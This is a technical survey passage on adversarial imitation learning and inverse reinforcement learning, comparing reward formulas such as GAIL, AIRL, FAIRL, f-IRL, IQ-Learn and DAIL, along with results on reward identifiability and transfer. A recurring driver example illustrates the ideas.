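The first four formulas give a higher reward to whichever road the learner takes too seldom. This includes u, so the objection to it seems mistaken. Its average is always 1, but a policy step holds the two rewards fixed, so the learner still gains by moving towards the main road. FAIRL does the opposite, giving the back road a higher reward when the learner takes it too often. Its average reward has the right value, but the reinforcement learning step does not follow the gradient of that value.

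FAIRL nevertheless trained good policies in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that -u log u rises with u until u reaches about 0.37, where D is 0.27, and then falls. An unskilled learner spends most of its time where u is well below 0.37, so the reward guides it most of the way towards the expert's behaviour. But the formula was harder to tune, and it did badly when Chirra and colleagues tested it in 2025.

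In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) disputed the claim that AIRL as published minimises the reverse KL. The derivation of that claim assumes an ordinary discriminator that can express the full density ratio. AIRL's discriminator contains the learner's policy, and if it expressed the full ratio, its f would change with the learner and could no longer serve as a fixed reward. The "AIRL" in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments had an ordinary discriminator, so it produced a policy but no separate reward.

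### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

The forward KL is large when the learner misses something the expert does, and the reverse KL is large when the learner does something the expert never does. If the learner can match the expert exactly, both reach zero at the same policy, so the choice between them matters only when it can't. For example, a driver might pass a traffic island on the left on half her trips and on the right on the others, while the learner's policy can represent only one steering angle plus some noise. Minimizing the forward KL should make the learner cover both sides by aiming at the island with a lot of noise, while minimizing the reverse KL should make it pick one side.

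In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argued for the reverse KL on the grounds that in many tasks it is enough to imitate any one of the expert's ways of doing the task, and that behavioural cloning and GAIL often interpolate between them.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether this preference for one mode explains why adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning, which uses the forward KL on actions. The alternative explanation was that adversarial methods also match the states the expert visits. On four simulated walking and running tasks, they compared cloning with the AIRL and FAIRL reward formulas. With four demonstrations, cloning scored -62 on HalfCheetah and 82 on Ant. The AIRL formula scored 8,043 and 6,024, and FAIRL scored 7,924 and 6,607. They concluded that matching states explains the advantage.

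The FAIRL scores are weak support for this, since FAIRL's updates do not really descend the forward KL. DAgger gives better support, because it uses the same loss as cloning but trains on different states. It scored 8,418 and 6,978 with 32 demonstrations and an expert to query. On these tasks, a learner that gets feedback on its own states does well, and the choice between the two divergences makes little difference. The tasks did not include an expert with several distinct ways of acting, which is where Ke and colleagues expected a difference.

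### Rewards that lengthen or shorten the episode

In many tasks the learner's actions affect how long the episode lasts, so the sign of the rewards matters. A walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and the driver's ends when she gets home. Most implementations stop adding up rewards at that point, which is equivalent to giving a reward of zero at every later step.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* shows what goes wrong with a three-state example, adapted here to the driver. She drives from the office to the junction, then home. A learner drives to the junction, turns back to the office, returns to the junction and then goes home. If every visit counts equally, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for driving from the office to the junction, 0 for turning back and 2/3 for the last leg. GAIL's rewards for these are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With gamma at 0.99, the direct trip earns 1.78 and the trip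 with the detour earns 2.44. The discriminator identifies the detour perfectly, but the learner still gets more reward by taking it, because it collects the reward for the first leg twice.

A formula that is always negative, such as log D, has the opposite fault. Every step lowers the total reward, so a walking robot can do best by falling over immediately. AIRL's log u can take either sign, but early in training the classifier easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the learner again gains by ending the episode.

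*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* fixes this by adding an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input to the discriminator marks this state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. An expert who goes straight home spends more of her discounted time at home than the learner does, so being at home earns a little more than 0.69 per step. In the example, with the occupancy measures discounted in the usual way, the direct trip now earns 70.0 and the detour 69.0.

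The bias can be large. The same team trained a hopping robot with GAIL's formula and an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning. A good imitation score on a task that rewards staying upright is therefore poor evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert. On two tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block, the bias hurt learning instead. With 600 human demonstrations, GAIL's formula failed completely without the absorbing state, while the corrected version learned quickly.

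*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* also reduced the interaction with the environment that GAIL needs, by a factor of about ten on average, by reusing old samples of the learner's behaviour. This means comparing the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies instead of the current one. Importance sampling can again correct for this, but the team found the correction unnecessary in practice.

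### A machine search for a better formula, 2025

All these formulas come from divergences that mathematicians defined for other purposes. Chirra and colleagues instead searched for a reward formula by trial and error, starting with four formulas: AIRL's, GAIL's, log D and FAIRL's. In each of ten generations, they picked 20 pairs of formulas and gave each pair, as code with its scores, to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote a new formula intended to combine their strengths. They trained a policy with each new formula and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's using the Wasserstein distance. This is roughly the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it has to move. They kept the best ten formulas for the next generation. The search covered 200 candidates in about three hours, all on a simplified version of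 the video game Space Invaders.

The winner was

reward = 0.5 × sigmoid(log u) × (tanh(log u) + 1)

which simplifies to u/(1 + u) × u²/(1 + u²). The first factor is D, and the second is a steeper version of D. On the game used for the search, the formula reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the score by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the four starting formulas.

Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method DAIL and explain its success by where the log ratios fall during training. Most lie between -1 and 0, with a tail down to about -2 that comes from nearly random behaviour. Under GAIL's formula, a step with a log ratio of -2 receives 18% of the reward for a step that matches the expert. Under the new formula it receives less than 1%, so random behaviour gets almost no reward, while small improvements near the expert still raise the reward noticeably. The new rewards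 also stay between 0 and 1.

They then tested the formula on two other simple games and five simulated control tasks, with 16 runs each. It clearly outperformed the older formulas on the games. On the control tasks, its average was better than any of theirs, but its median was slightly lower than AIRL's. On Reacher it scored 0.63, where 1 is the expert's level, while a formula derived from another standard divergence, the squared Hellinger, scored 0.94. On the three games, GAIL did better than the new formula under two of the five smoothness settings tried for the discriminator, one of which was no constraint. The search had used a third setting, so the formula is partly adapted to one kind of discriminator.

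The new formula never gives a negative reward, which may account for part of its success on the games. Chirra and colleagues fixed episode length in the control tasks but not in the games, and they suggest that AIRL and log D did badly on the games because their mostly negative rewards encouraged the learner to end the game early.

They also warned that DAIL's reward formula does not correspond to any f-divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. This seems too pessimistic, because the formula rises steadily with u, and for any such formula one can solve reward = u × f'(u) - f(u), up to a constant, for a convex f. A bigger problem is that the guarantee in practice requires a discriminator at its optimum in every round. A better formula also does not bring the method closer to the expert's objective, since DAIL's reward is 0.25 for everything when the learner matches the expert.

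### A reward stored outside the discriminator

Some demonstrations record states but not actions, such as a driving log that gives the car's position but not the steering. A discriminator trained only on states estimates the ratio of the expert's state distribution to the learner's, and the learner can use this to match where the expert goes without seeing the expert's actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues pointed out that the target distribution doesn't have to come from an expert. They used a short program to draw lines and points in space and trained a simulated arm to spend its time there. The arm pushed its object much less well than one trained on the real reward.

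Ni and colleagues used the state ratio to learn a reward that outlasts the training. Their method, f-IRL, has a separate reward function r_theta(s), and a policy that maximises this reward plus entropy. They asked how the divergence between the expert's states and this policy's states changes with theta, and derived an exact answer:

gradient of D_f = 1/(alpha × T) × covariance of [ sum over t of h(u(s_t)), sum over t of gradient of r_theta(s_t) ]

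Here alpha is the weight on entropy, T is the length of the trajectory, and h(u) is f(u) - u × f'(u), the negative of the f-MAX reward. The covariance is over the learner's trajectories. Since h falls as u rises, gradient descent raises the reward of states on trajectories where the expert's states are over-represented. The discriminator is used only to supply u.

In the driver example, the two roads are two states, with a reward of theta for the main road and zero for the back road. When theta is 0, the learner takes each road half the time. For the forward KL, h is -1.6 on the main road and -0.4 on the back road, and the covariance is -0.3. Descent therefore raises theta at a rate of 0.3, the same gradient that maximum likelihood gave for this junction. The updates stop when theta is 1.39. The discriminator then gives the same output for both roads, as GAIL's does at convergence, but theta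 still encodes the driver's preference.

However, the policy has to be close to optimal for the current reward before each update, which brings back some of the planning that adversarial methods avoided. Ni and colleagues kept this manageable by starting each round from the previous policy. They also found that when the learner is far from the expert, its trajectories contain too little information to improve the reward, so they mixed the expert's trajectories into the covariance. This biases the gradient until the learner matches the expert.

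Ni and colleagues tested f-IRL with one demonstration on four control tasks. The forward-KL version reached between 82% and 94% of the expert's return. In a more telling test, they trained new agents from scratch on the saved rewards. These agents reached 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant. Maximum entropy IRL with a neural-network reward did about equally well, with 93%, 92%, 96% and 79% on the same tasks. AIRL failed on most of the tasks, even after what they called "tremendous tuning". They had rebuilt AIRL around a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the failure is as much evidence of AIRL's fragility as of a problem with its principle.

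On Fu and colleagues' test with the disabled ant, the f-IRL reward scored 141.1 and the maximum entropy IRL reward scored 145.5. The scores for AIRL and the true reward were the ones Fu and colleagues had published, so the comparison mixes two implementations. Still, the rewards recovered by all three methods scored between 41% and 46% as high as the true reward on that task, so transfer apparently did not depend on the discriminator. All three methods restricted the reward to states and fitted it with a model of how rewards produce behaviour.

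To show that f-IRL can recover the true reward up to a constant, Ni and colleagues rely on Fu and colleagues' first theorem, with the same conditions on the reward and the dynamics. The theorem also assumes that the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy, but matching how often the expert visits each state does not ensure that. For example, two drivers who circle a ring road in opposite directions follow different policies but spend the same amount of time at every junction.

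### ValueDICE and IQ-Learn

Two later methods dropped the separate discriminator. Both exploit the cancellation that made potential shaping harmless. ValueDICE, which Ilya Kostrikov, Ofir Nachum and Jonathan Tompson introduced in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2020), writes the quantity that a discriminator would estimate as a difference between successive steps:

x(s,a) = nu(s,a) - gamma × average of nu(next state, next action)

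Estimating the ratio normally requires averaging x over the learner's pairs, so the learner has to practise. But because the nu terms cancel from one step to the next, this average equals (1 - gamma) times the average of nu at the start. The remaining calculation uses only the expert's log and the starting states, so the learner can train without practising.

At the optimum, x is log(p_L/p_E) plus a constant. Once the learner matches the expert, x is the same for every state and action, as with GAIL, so no usable reward remains.

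IQ-Learn, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, does leave a reward. It learns one function, Q, and takes both the policy and the reward from it. The policy is exp(Q - V), as in the maximum causal entropy model, and the reward is Q(s,a) minus gamma times the average V of the next state. Training maximises

average over expert pairs of phi( Q(s,a) - gamma × V(next state) ) - (1 - gamma) × average of V(start)

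where phi is a concave function that discourages extreme rewards. If phi(r) is simply r, this is the log-likelihood from maximum entropy IRL, multiplied by (1 - gamma). There is no contest between two networks, because the best policy for a given Q is known in advance.

With phi(r) = r, the reward gap between the roads at the driver's junction is again 1.39. With phi(r) = r - r²/4, the gap shrinks to 0.96 and the learner takes the main road on only 72% of evenings, so the penalty that steadies training distorts both the reward and the behaviour. IQ-Learn's reward also usually depends on the action, so it can contain the same shaping that made AIRL's unrestricted reward fail after the dynamics changed.

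The evidence on whether adversarial or non-adversarial methods imitate better is mixed. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of algorithms in the same experimental set-up, and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods. Chirra and colleagues (2025) found that DAIL, an adversarial method, did better than IQ-Learn, a non-adversarial one. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, DAIL scored between 0.88 and 1.72 on four control tasks, and IQ-Learn scored between -0.32 and 0.03. They used the official IQ-Learn code, but its near-random scores may mean that its settings did not suit their tasks. They also cite two studies from 2024 in which adversarial methods did as well as non-adversarial ones or better.

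### When the classifier separates them for the wrong reason

Every reward formula above takes the density ratio as given, but in practice the classifier has to estimate it from samples. The estimate is worst at the start of training, when learner and expert have little in common, and the reward formula can make this worse. If D is 0.001 for one clumsy manoeuvre and 0.0001 for another, the odds that the expert produced the first are ten times higher, but GAIL's rewards for them are 0.0010 and 0.0001, which a learner can hardly tell apart. With log u, the rewards are -6.9 and -9.2.

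The usual remedies deliberately weaken the classifier. Ghasemipour and colleagues limited the logit to between -10 and 10. They also used a *gradient penalty*, which penalises abrupt changes in the discriminator's output between similar inputs. Its scores then rise gradually from the learner's behaviour to the expert's instead of jumping at a boundary between them, so the learner can use the slope to move towards the expert's behaviour. But a weakened classifier no longer outputs the true ratio, so the results about divergences hold only approximately.

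A classifier that judges single steps can memorise a short log too. If its input includes precise coordinates, it may give a faultless new trip a low score because the coordinates are new. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2019) limits how much information about each sample the classifier can use, so it has to rely on broader patterns.

The most troublesome failure can occur even when the behaviours overlap well and the log is long. Suppose the driver recorded her trips in dry weather and the learner practises in the rain. A classifier that receives camera images can separate the two perfectly from the road surface alone, so minimising its loss doesn't require learning anything about turns. The learner gets a low reward however it drives, because its actions don't affect the weather. More demonstrations from dry evenings would not help. The problem is the density ratio itself, since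 the two distributions of images differ and the estimate correctly reflects that.

Konrad Zolna and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), using robot arms that learned from camera images and demonstrations by human operators. They required the discriminator to do no better than chance on images that contain no information about the task, such as those from the start of an episode, before either agent has acted. This prevents features that reveal the source of those images, such as lighting, from contributing to the reward. However, the designer has to know which images are uninformative, which requires a judgement about what the task is.

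*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generalises the complaint by distinguishing data alignment from task alignment. A reward is aligned with the data if it explains the demonstrations well, and with the task if optimising it gets the task done. For example, a reward for driving on dry roads at 6 p.m. fits a log of someone's drives home very well, but an agent can maximise it without getting home. The proposal is to treat the demonstrations as weak evidence that narrows the reward down to a set of candidates, and to train a policy that does well across the set instead of committing to the reward that fits best. This protects against one bad candidate, provided the set also contains rewards that capture the task.

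### Demonstrations from machines and from people

By 2021, researchers could choose among many divergences, reward formulas, penalties and network designs, but had rarely tested them together. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built a general framework with more than 50 such choices and trained over 500,000 agents. Many results confirmed common practice, but some contradicted earlier papers.

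Their most important finding for learning from people is that synthetic demonstrations, which come from trained agents, are not a good stand-in for human ones. They used both kinds and found that an algorithm selected on synthetic data may perform poorly with human data. Evaluating on synthetic data alone was very common.

Most of the evidence in this area comes from that practice. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained their experts with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy, and noted that such an expert should behave exactly as maximum entropy IRL assumes. Ni and colleagues used the same algorithm for the experts in their control tasks, so f-IRL recovered its rewards from demonstrators that very nearly fit this assumption. People, by contrast, pause, change their minds, and do the same task differently on different days. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* did include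 people, who controlled a simulated robot arm through a virtual-reality headset, and the learner handled their noisy demonstrations. But that experiment measured only whether the arm completed the task, not whether the discriminator had captured what the people were trying to do. In 2025, four years after Orsini and colleagues' warning, Chirra and colleagues still took all their demonstrations from trained agents.

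## What a perfectly observed policy reveals about the reward, 2021 to 2026

Real demonstrations are few, and people depart from the models that researchers fit to them. Suppose instead that a researcher has watched the driver for so many evenings that she knows the exact probability of every turn at every junction. She also knows where each turn leads, and the driver follows the maximum causal entropy model perfectly. The choice of discriminator or divergence no longer matters, because both are used to estimate the turn probabilities she already knows. How much does she then know about what the driver wants?

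In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why the answer matters by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that models fitted to people's behaviour under one government policy can fail under another, because people change their decision rules when the policy changes. Likewise, predicting what the driver will do on different roads may require knowing her actual reward.

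### One reward for every value function

In the maximum causal entropy model, the log-probability of an action is its soft advantage, Q - V, divided by the weight on entropy, lambda. Writing Q out and rearranging gives a formula for the reward:

r(s,a) = lambda × log pi(a|s) + v(s) - gamma × average of v(next state)

The researcher knows everything on the right side of the equation except v, the soft value of each state. Cao and colleagues proved that she can choose any function for v, and that each choice yields exactly one reward that makes the observed policy optimal and has v as its soft value.

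The formula itself shows that there is at most one such reward. It is less obvious that the reward it produces really has v as its soft value, rather than some other function V. Take lambda as 1 and let g be the difference V - v. Substituting the reward into the definition of V gives

exp g(s) = average over the expert's actions of exp( gamma × average of g(next state) )

At the state where g takes its smallest value, m, every next state has a g of at least m, so the right-hand side is at least exp(gamma × m). Hence m ≥ gamma × m, and since gamma is below 1, m can't be negative. The same argument at the state where g is largest shows that the largest value can't be positive. So g is zero everywhere and V equals v.

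Counting the unknowns gives the same result. In a town with 1,000 junctions and three turns at each, the reward consists of 3,000 numbers. The policy supplies only 2,000 independent numbers, because the three probabilities at each junction add up to one. That leaves 1,000 free numbers, one for each junction.

The small environment used earlier to test AIRL shows how much the reward can still vary. From S, action L leads to G and action R leads to P, and G and P both lead to the same end state. The true reward is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, gamma is 0.9, and the expert picks L 71% of the time. Each row below uses a different v in the formula. The last column gives how often an agent trained on the resulting reward reaches G after L and R swap effects.

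| Value function put in | Reward for L in S | Reward for R in S | Reward in G | Reward in P | Reaches G after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one: 1.24 in S, 1 in G, 0 in P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 71% |
| Zero everywhere | -0.34 | -1.24 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| 5 in P, zero elsewhere | -0.34 | -5.74 | 0 | 5 | 0.005% |

All three rewards produce the same behaviour before the swap. The second is the advantage that AIRL learns when its reward may depend on the action. The third makes P the best place to be, but it also heavily penalises the action that leads there. Going right is therefore worth -5.74 + 0.9 × 5 = -1.24, against -0.34 for going left, the same gap of 0.9 as under the true reward. After the swap, the penalised action leads to G, and the agent ends up in P on all but about one trip in 20,000.

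### A second environment, or a second discount factor

The researcher can't recover the reward from the policy alone because an action's Q-value combines its immediate reward with the value of where it leads. Cao and colleagues showed that observing the expert in a second environment can separate the two.

Suppose L itself brings a more reward than R, and G is better than P by D. The expert's log odds of choosing L are then a + 0.9 × D before the swap and a - 0.9 × D after it. If the expert wants to reach G, the log odds are 0.9 and then -0.9, so a must be 0 and D must be 1. If the expert just likes pressing L, they are 0.9 both times, so a is 0.9 and D is 0. Both experts have log odds of 0.9 before the swap, so the original environment alone can't distinguish them.

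Changing the discount factor works the same way. If a second expert has the same reward but a gamma of 0.5, her log odds of picking L are 0.5, so she picks it 62% of the time instead of 71%. Solving a + 0.9 × D = 0.9 and a + 0.5 × D = 0.5 again gives a = 0 and D = 1.

In general, Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) - gamma1 × average1 of w(next state) = u(s) - gamma2 × average2 of u(next state)

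can hold for every state and action only when w or u is constant. The subscripts mark the discount factors and dynamics of the two environments. When the condition holds, either exactly one reward explains both policies, up to a constant added everywhere, or no reward does. The second outcome is useful too, because it tells the researcher that the two experts don't share a reward or don't follow the model. There is one equation for each state and action, and only two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds if the actions have varied enough effects. It fails in the small environment even with the swap. The comparison fixes D, but the reward for being in S stays free, as it did for AIRL.

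Two environments that barely differ can satisfy the condition but help very little in practice. Suppose the two discount factors are 0.90 and 0.89. The log odds are then also 0.90 and 0.89, and D is their difference divided by 0.01. An error of 0.01 in either log odds shifts the estimate of D by 1, enough to erase the preference for G or double it. Measuring log odds that precisely requires nearly 50,000 observed choices. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the same error shifts D by only 0.025. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies cause only small errors in the answer.

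Observing an expert as a deadline approaches can replace observing her in a second environment. Apart from any final payoff, which the researcher already knows, her choices on the last step reflect only immediate reward. With more steps left, they also reflect where each action leads. With no final payoff, the expert in S would choose L and R equally often with one move left, but would choose L 71% of the time with two left. Cao and colleagues turned this into a theorem for rewards that don't change over time. One version applies when every action has a deterministic outcome, the expert can stay in the starting state, and every state is within d steps of the start. Observing how her policy changes over a horizon of at least d + 1 steps then determines the reward up to a constant.

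### What noisy and perfect experts leave open

Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also let it depend on the next state, which adds a second kind of freedom. They call it *S'-redistribution*, where S' is the next state. It covers any change to the reward that keeps the average over next states the same, including any change to the reward for moves that never happen. For example, if the main road leads to the bridge nine times in ten and otherwise to the station, adding 1 for arriving at the bridge and subtracting 9 for arriving at the station leaves the average unchanged.

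Skalse and colleagues proved that a maximum causal entropy policy fixes the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, and no further. The same holds for a *Boltzmann-rational* policy, which chooses actions with probability proportional to

exp( beta × optimal advantage of the action )

where beta sets how consistently the expert picks the better action. Such an expert makes mistakes but judges each action as if she would make none afterwards, while a maximum causal entropy expert allows for her own later randomness. Potential shaping is the freedom that Cao and colleagues found, since replacing one v by another shapes the reward by the difference.

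An expert who never errs reveals much less about the reward. Suppose a driver faces three roads and always takes the main one. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the main, river and back roads explain this, and so do 2, -1,000 and 1.9. Any reward that makes the same actions optimal fits her behavior. Even identifying the optimal actions requires assuming that she takes each of them at least some of the time. If she always takes one of two equally good roads out of habit, the researcher can't tell whether the other is worse or equally good.

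In the environment where it was learned, a reward inferred from either noisy expert ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, because potential shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and redistribution changes no policy's return. Skalse and Abate therefore describe the ambiguity of these two models as unproblematic, provided the expert follows the model and the environment stays the same. The full ordering is useful because reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy, and a policy that scores better than another on the learned reward is also better under the true one. A perfect expert's policy doesn't guarantee this ordering, except in an environment with one state and two actions. Using a reward learned from that policy, a planner that failed to find the main road might settle for the back road at 1.9 when the driver would have preferred the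 river road.

### A distance between rewards

Two rewards either rank all policies in the same order or they don't, but a learned reward is usually a little wrong, and checking the order doesn't show how wrong. Subtracting one reward from the other entry by entry is a poor way to measure this. The difference between a reward and its double can be large even though they rank every policy identically, and a very small reward is close to its negative even though the two rank policies in opposite order.

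Skalse and Abate measure the gap between two rewards with a family of distances called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". Their standard version first replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. It then divides each replacement by its own size, so that doubling a reward has no effect, and takes half the straight-line distance between the two results. The STARC distance lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

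For example, a driver might choose among the same three roads every evening, with no other states to consider. Her rewards for the roads are 2, 1 and 0. The first step subtracts the average, which leaves 1, 0 and -1, and the second divides by 1.41. A learned reward of 50, 30 and 10 gives the same values after both steps, so its distance from hers is 0. A learned reward of 1, 2 and 0, which swaps her top two roads, is at distance 0.5. The reversed reward, 0, 1 and 2, is at distance 1.

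The distance limits how much a person can lose when a machine optimises the wrong reward. Suppose policy B scores at least as high as policy A under the learned reward. Then

true return of A - true return of B ≤ U × (best true return - worst true return) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also a bound in the other direction. For any two rewards, some pair of policies A and B loses at least a fixed fraction of the same product. A small distance is therefore both enough to keep the worst loss small and necessary for it.

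The bound covers every change in policy that doesn't lower the expected learned reward, including changes that don't maximise it. With learned rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for the main, river and back roads, a planner that optimises fully takes the river road, and the driver loses 1 of the 2 points that separate her best road from her worst. A planner could also move from the main road to a coin flip between the river and back roads. The expected learned reward stays at 1, but the driver's expected true return falls from 2 to 0.5, a loss of three quarters of the range.

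### Why the good news ends when the environment changes

For the noisy experts, the STARC distance between the true and learned rewards is 0 in the training environment. But Skalse and Abate found that under even slightly different dynamics, the rewards that fit the expert include pairs at distance 1, the largest possible. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions have no effect on the next state.

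They explain the first result with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose, for example, that one reward gives 1 for each of those three moves, while another gives -1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards have the opposite signs for the corresponding moves to the left, and give 0 for moving straight up or down. On the slippery grid, observing a policy can't distinguish these rewards, and both encourage the robot to go right. If the floor dries and the robot goes exactly where it aims, the first reward still gives 1 for going right, but the second gives -1 for going right and 1 for going left.

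A smaller change than a dry floor can do the same damage if the reward values are extreme. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward function can add 1,000 for reaching X and subtract 1,000 for reaching Y without affecting the expert's behaviour. If the probability of reaching X rises to 51%, the action's expected reward increases by 20.

In the bridge example from the discussion of potential shaping, a potential of 10 on the bridge gives a bonus of 9 for arriving, which cancels the later penalty of 10 when gamma is 0.9. A planner with a discount factor of 0.95 values that penalty at 9.5, so crossing the bridge appears to lose half a point, though the driver faced no such loss. At 0.85, crossing appears to gain half a point. With a potential of 10,000, the half point would become 500, and the reward would still fit the driver's behaviour.

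These theorems concern the worst rewards in the set. A learner that favours small or simple rewards would probably not pick the one with values in the thousands, and limiting the size of rewards would weaken the example with X and Y. But any such protection comes from the learner's built-in biases, because the demonstrations fit the extreme reward equally well. Skalse and colleagues also note that the strongest version of the result for new dynamics requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state, as in the version of AIRL that transferred, there is nothing to redistribute.

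### AIRL in this light

According to AIRL's first theorem, IRL can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if all states are linked. Cao and colleagues found that this condition leaves the role of actions unclear and is too weak on some readings. Their counterexample has a single action that can lead from any state to any other. All the states are linked, but the expert has no choices, so her behavior reveals nothing about the reward.

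They also gave a corrected version, in which links are necessary and sufficient if every action has only one possible outcome, or if each state offers as many actions with independent outcomes as there are possible next states. "Independent" means that no action's outcome probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'.

This separates two problems that AIRL has with random transitions. Suppose L leads to G 80% of the time and to P otherwise, and R does the reverse. There are two actions and two possible next states, so the condition on outcomes holds. A researcher who knows the probabilities can work out that the log odds of L equal 0.9 × 0.6 × D. If she sees the expert pick L 63% of the time, the log odds are 0.54, and she correctly concludes that D is 1. The behaviour therefore contains enough information to recover the preference, but AIRL's decomposition loses it and, as noted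 earlier, can't fit such an expert exactly.

Cao and colleagues also showed how to check whether a state-only reward can explain a policy. Every action in a state must imply the same reward for that state. This gives many equations but only one unknown per state, so in a rich environment an expert who dislikes left turns will usually violate them. The check can't rule anything out in the small environment, because there is only one real choice and some difference between G and P always explains it. If the expert only likes pressing L, the state-only method still gives a 1-point preference for G. That result comes from the assumption that reward depends only on the state, and only a second environment could reveal the mistake.

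*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defends AIRL. Its condition for transfer, for a discount factor near 1, is that the matrix P - I has rank one less than the number of states. Here P gives the probability of each next state when the expert chooses the actions, and I is the identity matrix. P is unknown in realistic tasks, so the paper treats it as random, with all transition probabilities equally plausible in advance. As the number of states grows, one singular value of P - I is zero and the rest are close to 1, so the condition holds with high probability. The paper concludes that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL and the variance it adds to training, rather than from AIRL's design.

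The rank condition appears to be too weak. If two buttons do exactly the same thing in every state, the expert presses them equally often whatever she wants, so every state-only reward fits her behaviour. Yet P can easily have the required rank. If the buttons later start to do different things, an agent following the learned reward could end up anywhere. Averaging over the expert's actions to obtain P discards the comparison between actions, which was the only evidence about the reward. The random matrices also let every state lead directly to every other, whereas a car at one junction can drive directly to only a few others. The analysis does, however, extend to cases where the researcher knows the position of some obstacles.

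The practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to learn the reward with one algorithm and train on it with another. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) suits the first stage because it learns only from the current policy's recent behaviour, and AIRL's discriminator is supposed to compare the expert with the current policy. Soft actor-critic suits the second stage because it also reuses old experience, so it needs less new experience once the reward is fixed. While AIRL is still learning the reward, however, that reuse can destabilise it. *On Reward Transferability* reports that the combination improves transfer significantly. Such instability is also consistent with the trouble that Ni and colleagues had with their reimplementation of AIRL. Better training can bring AIRL closer to the reward identified under its assumptions, but it can't confirm that those assumptions hold.

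### How quickly the estimate improves

The theorems so far assume that the policy is known exactly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies how the error shrinks as the number of demonstrations, n, grows. It uses the min-max form of maximum causal entropy IRL, which GAIL is also based on.

Their main theorem assumes tasks of fixed length and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known, bounded features. The simplest case has actions with certain outcomes and an expert who follows the model for some choice of weights. Up to constants and logarithms, and once n is large enough, the theorem then gives

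(error in the weights)² measured in units of curvature ≤ beta × d / n

where beta is the weight on entropy. *Curvature* is how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's also falls in proportion to 1/n. Earlier guarantees for IRL's excess loss fell only with the square root of n, so ten times as many demonstrations reduced the bound by a factor of about three instead of ten. In this simple case no method can do much better, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved a lower bound of the same order on the error in the weights.

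The driver's original junction has one weight, the extra reward of the main road, with a true value of 1.39. She takes the main road 80% of the time, so the curvature is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The typical squared error is 1/(0.16 × n), so the estimate is typically off by 0.25 after 100 evenings and by half that after 400. The weight is harder to estimate for a more decisive driver. If she takes the main road 99% of the time, the weight is 4.6, but the curvature is only 0.0099, and the estimate is typically off by about 1 after 100 evenings.

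The theorem assumes some curvature in every direction. This rules out the ambiguity that the rest of the theory describes, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ along a direction with no curvature. If the features include such a direction, the result applies only to what remains after removing it. A direction with very little curvature satisfies the assumption, but the guarantee for it is weak. Suppose nearly all of a person's routes home have the same number of traffic lights. Her choices then give little evidence of how much she minds them, and a large error in that weight is tiny when measured in units of curvature. The same error would matter a great deal in a town where routes differ mainly in their traffic lights.

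Unlike Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's own 2024 analysis of reward recovery, the new theorem doesn't require the expert to cover all states. It also holds when no weights describe the expert exactly, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting weights, which needn't be anyone's true reward. The paper is purely theoretical, and its bounds apply to the exact solution of the min-max problem, which training a neural network against a discriminator may not reach.

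### Three ways to deal with the ambiguity

A designer can restrict the learned reward, for instance to functions of the state or to a few features. This takes no extra data, and AIRL's ant learned to crawl this way. But the restriction has to be correct, and the data can only sometimes show that it isn't. A milder version is to have the learner prefer simple or sparse rewards. Skalse and Abate note that the learned reward is then likely to be close to the true one if the true reward is likely to be simple and simple rewards that fit the same behaviour are close to each other. A person's values may not be simple in this sense.

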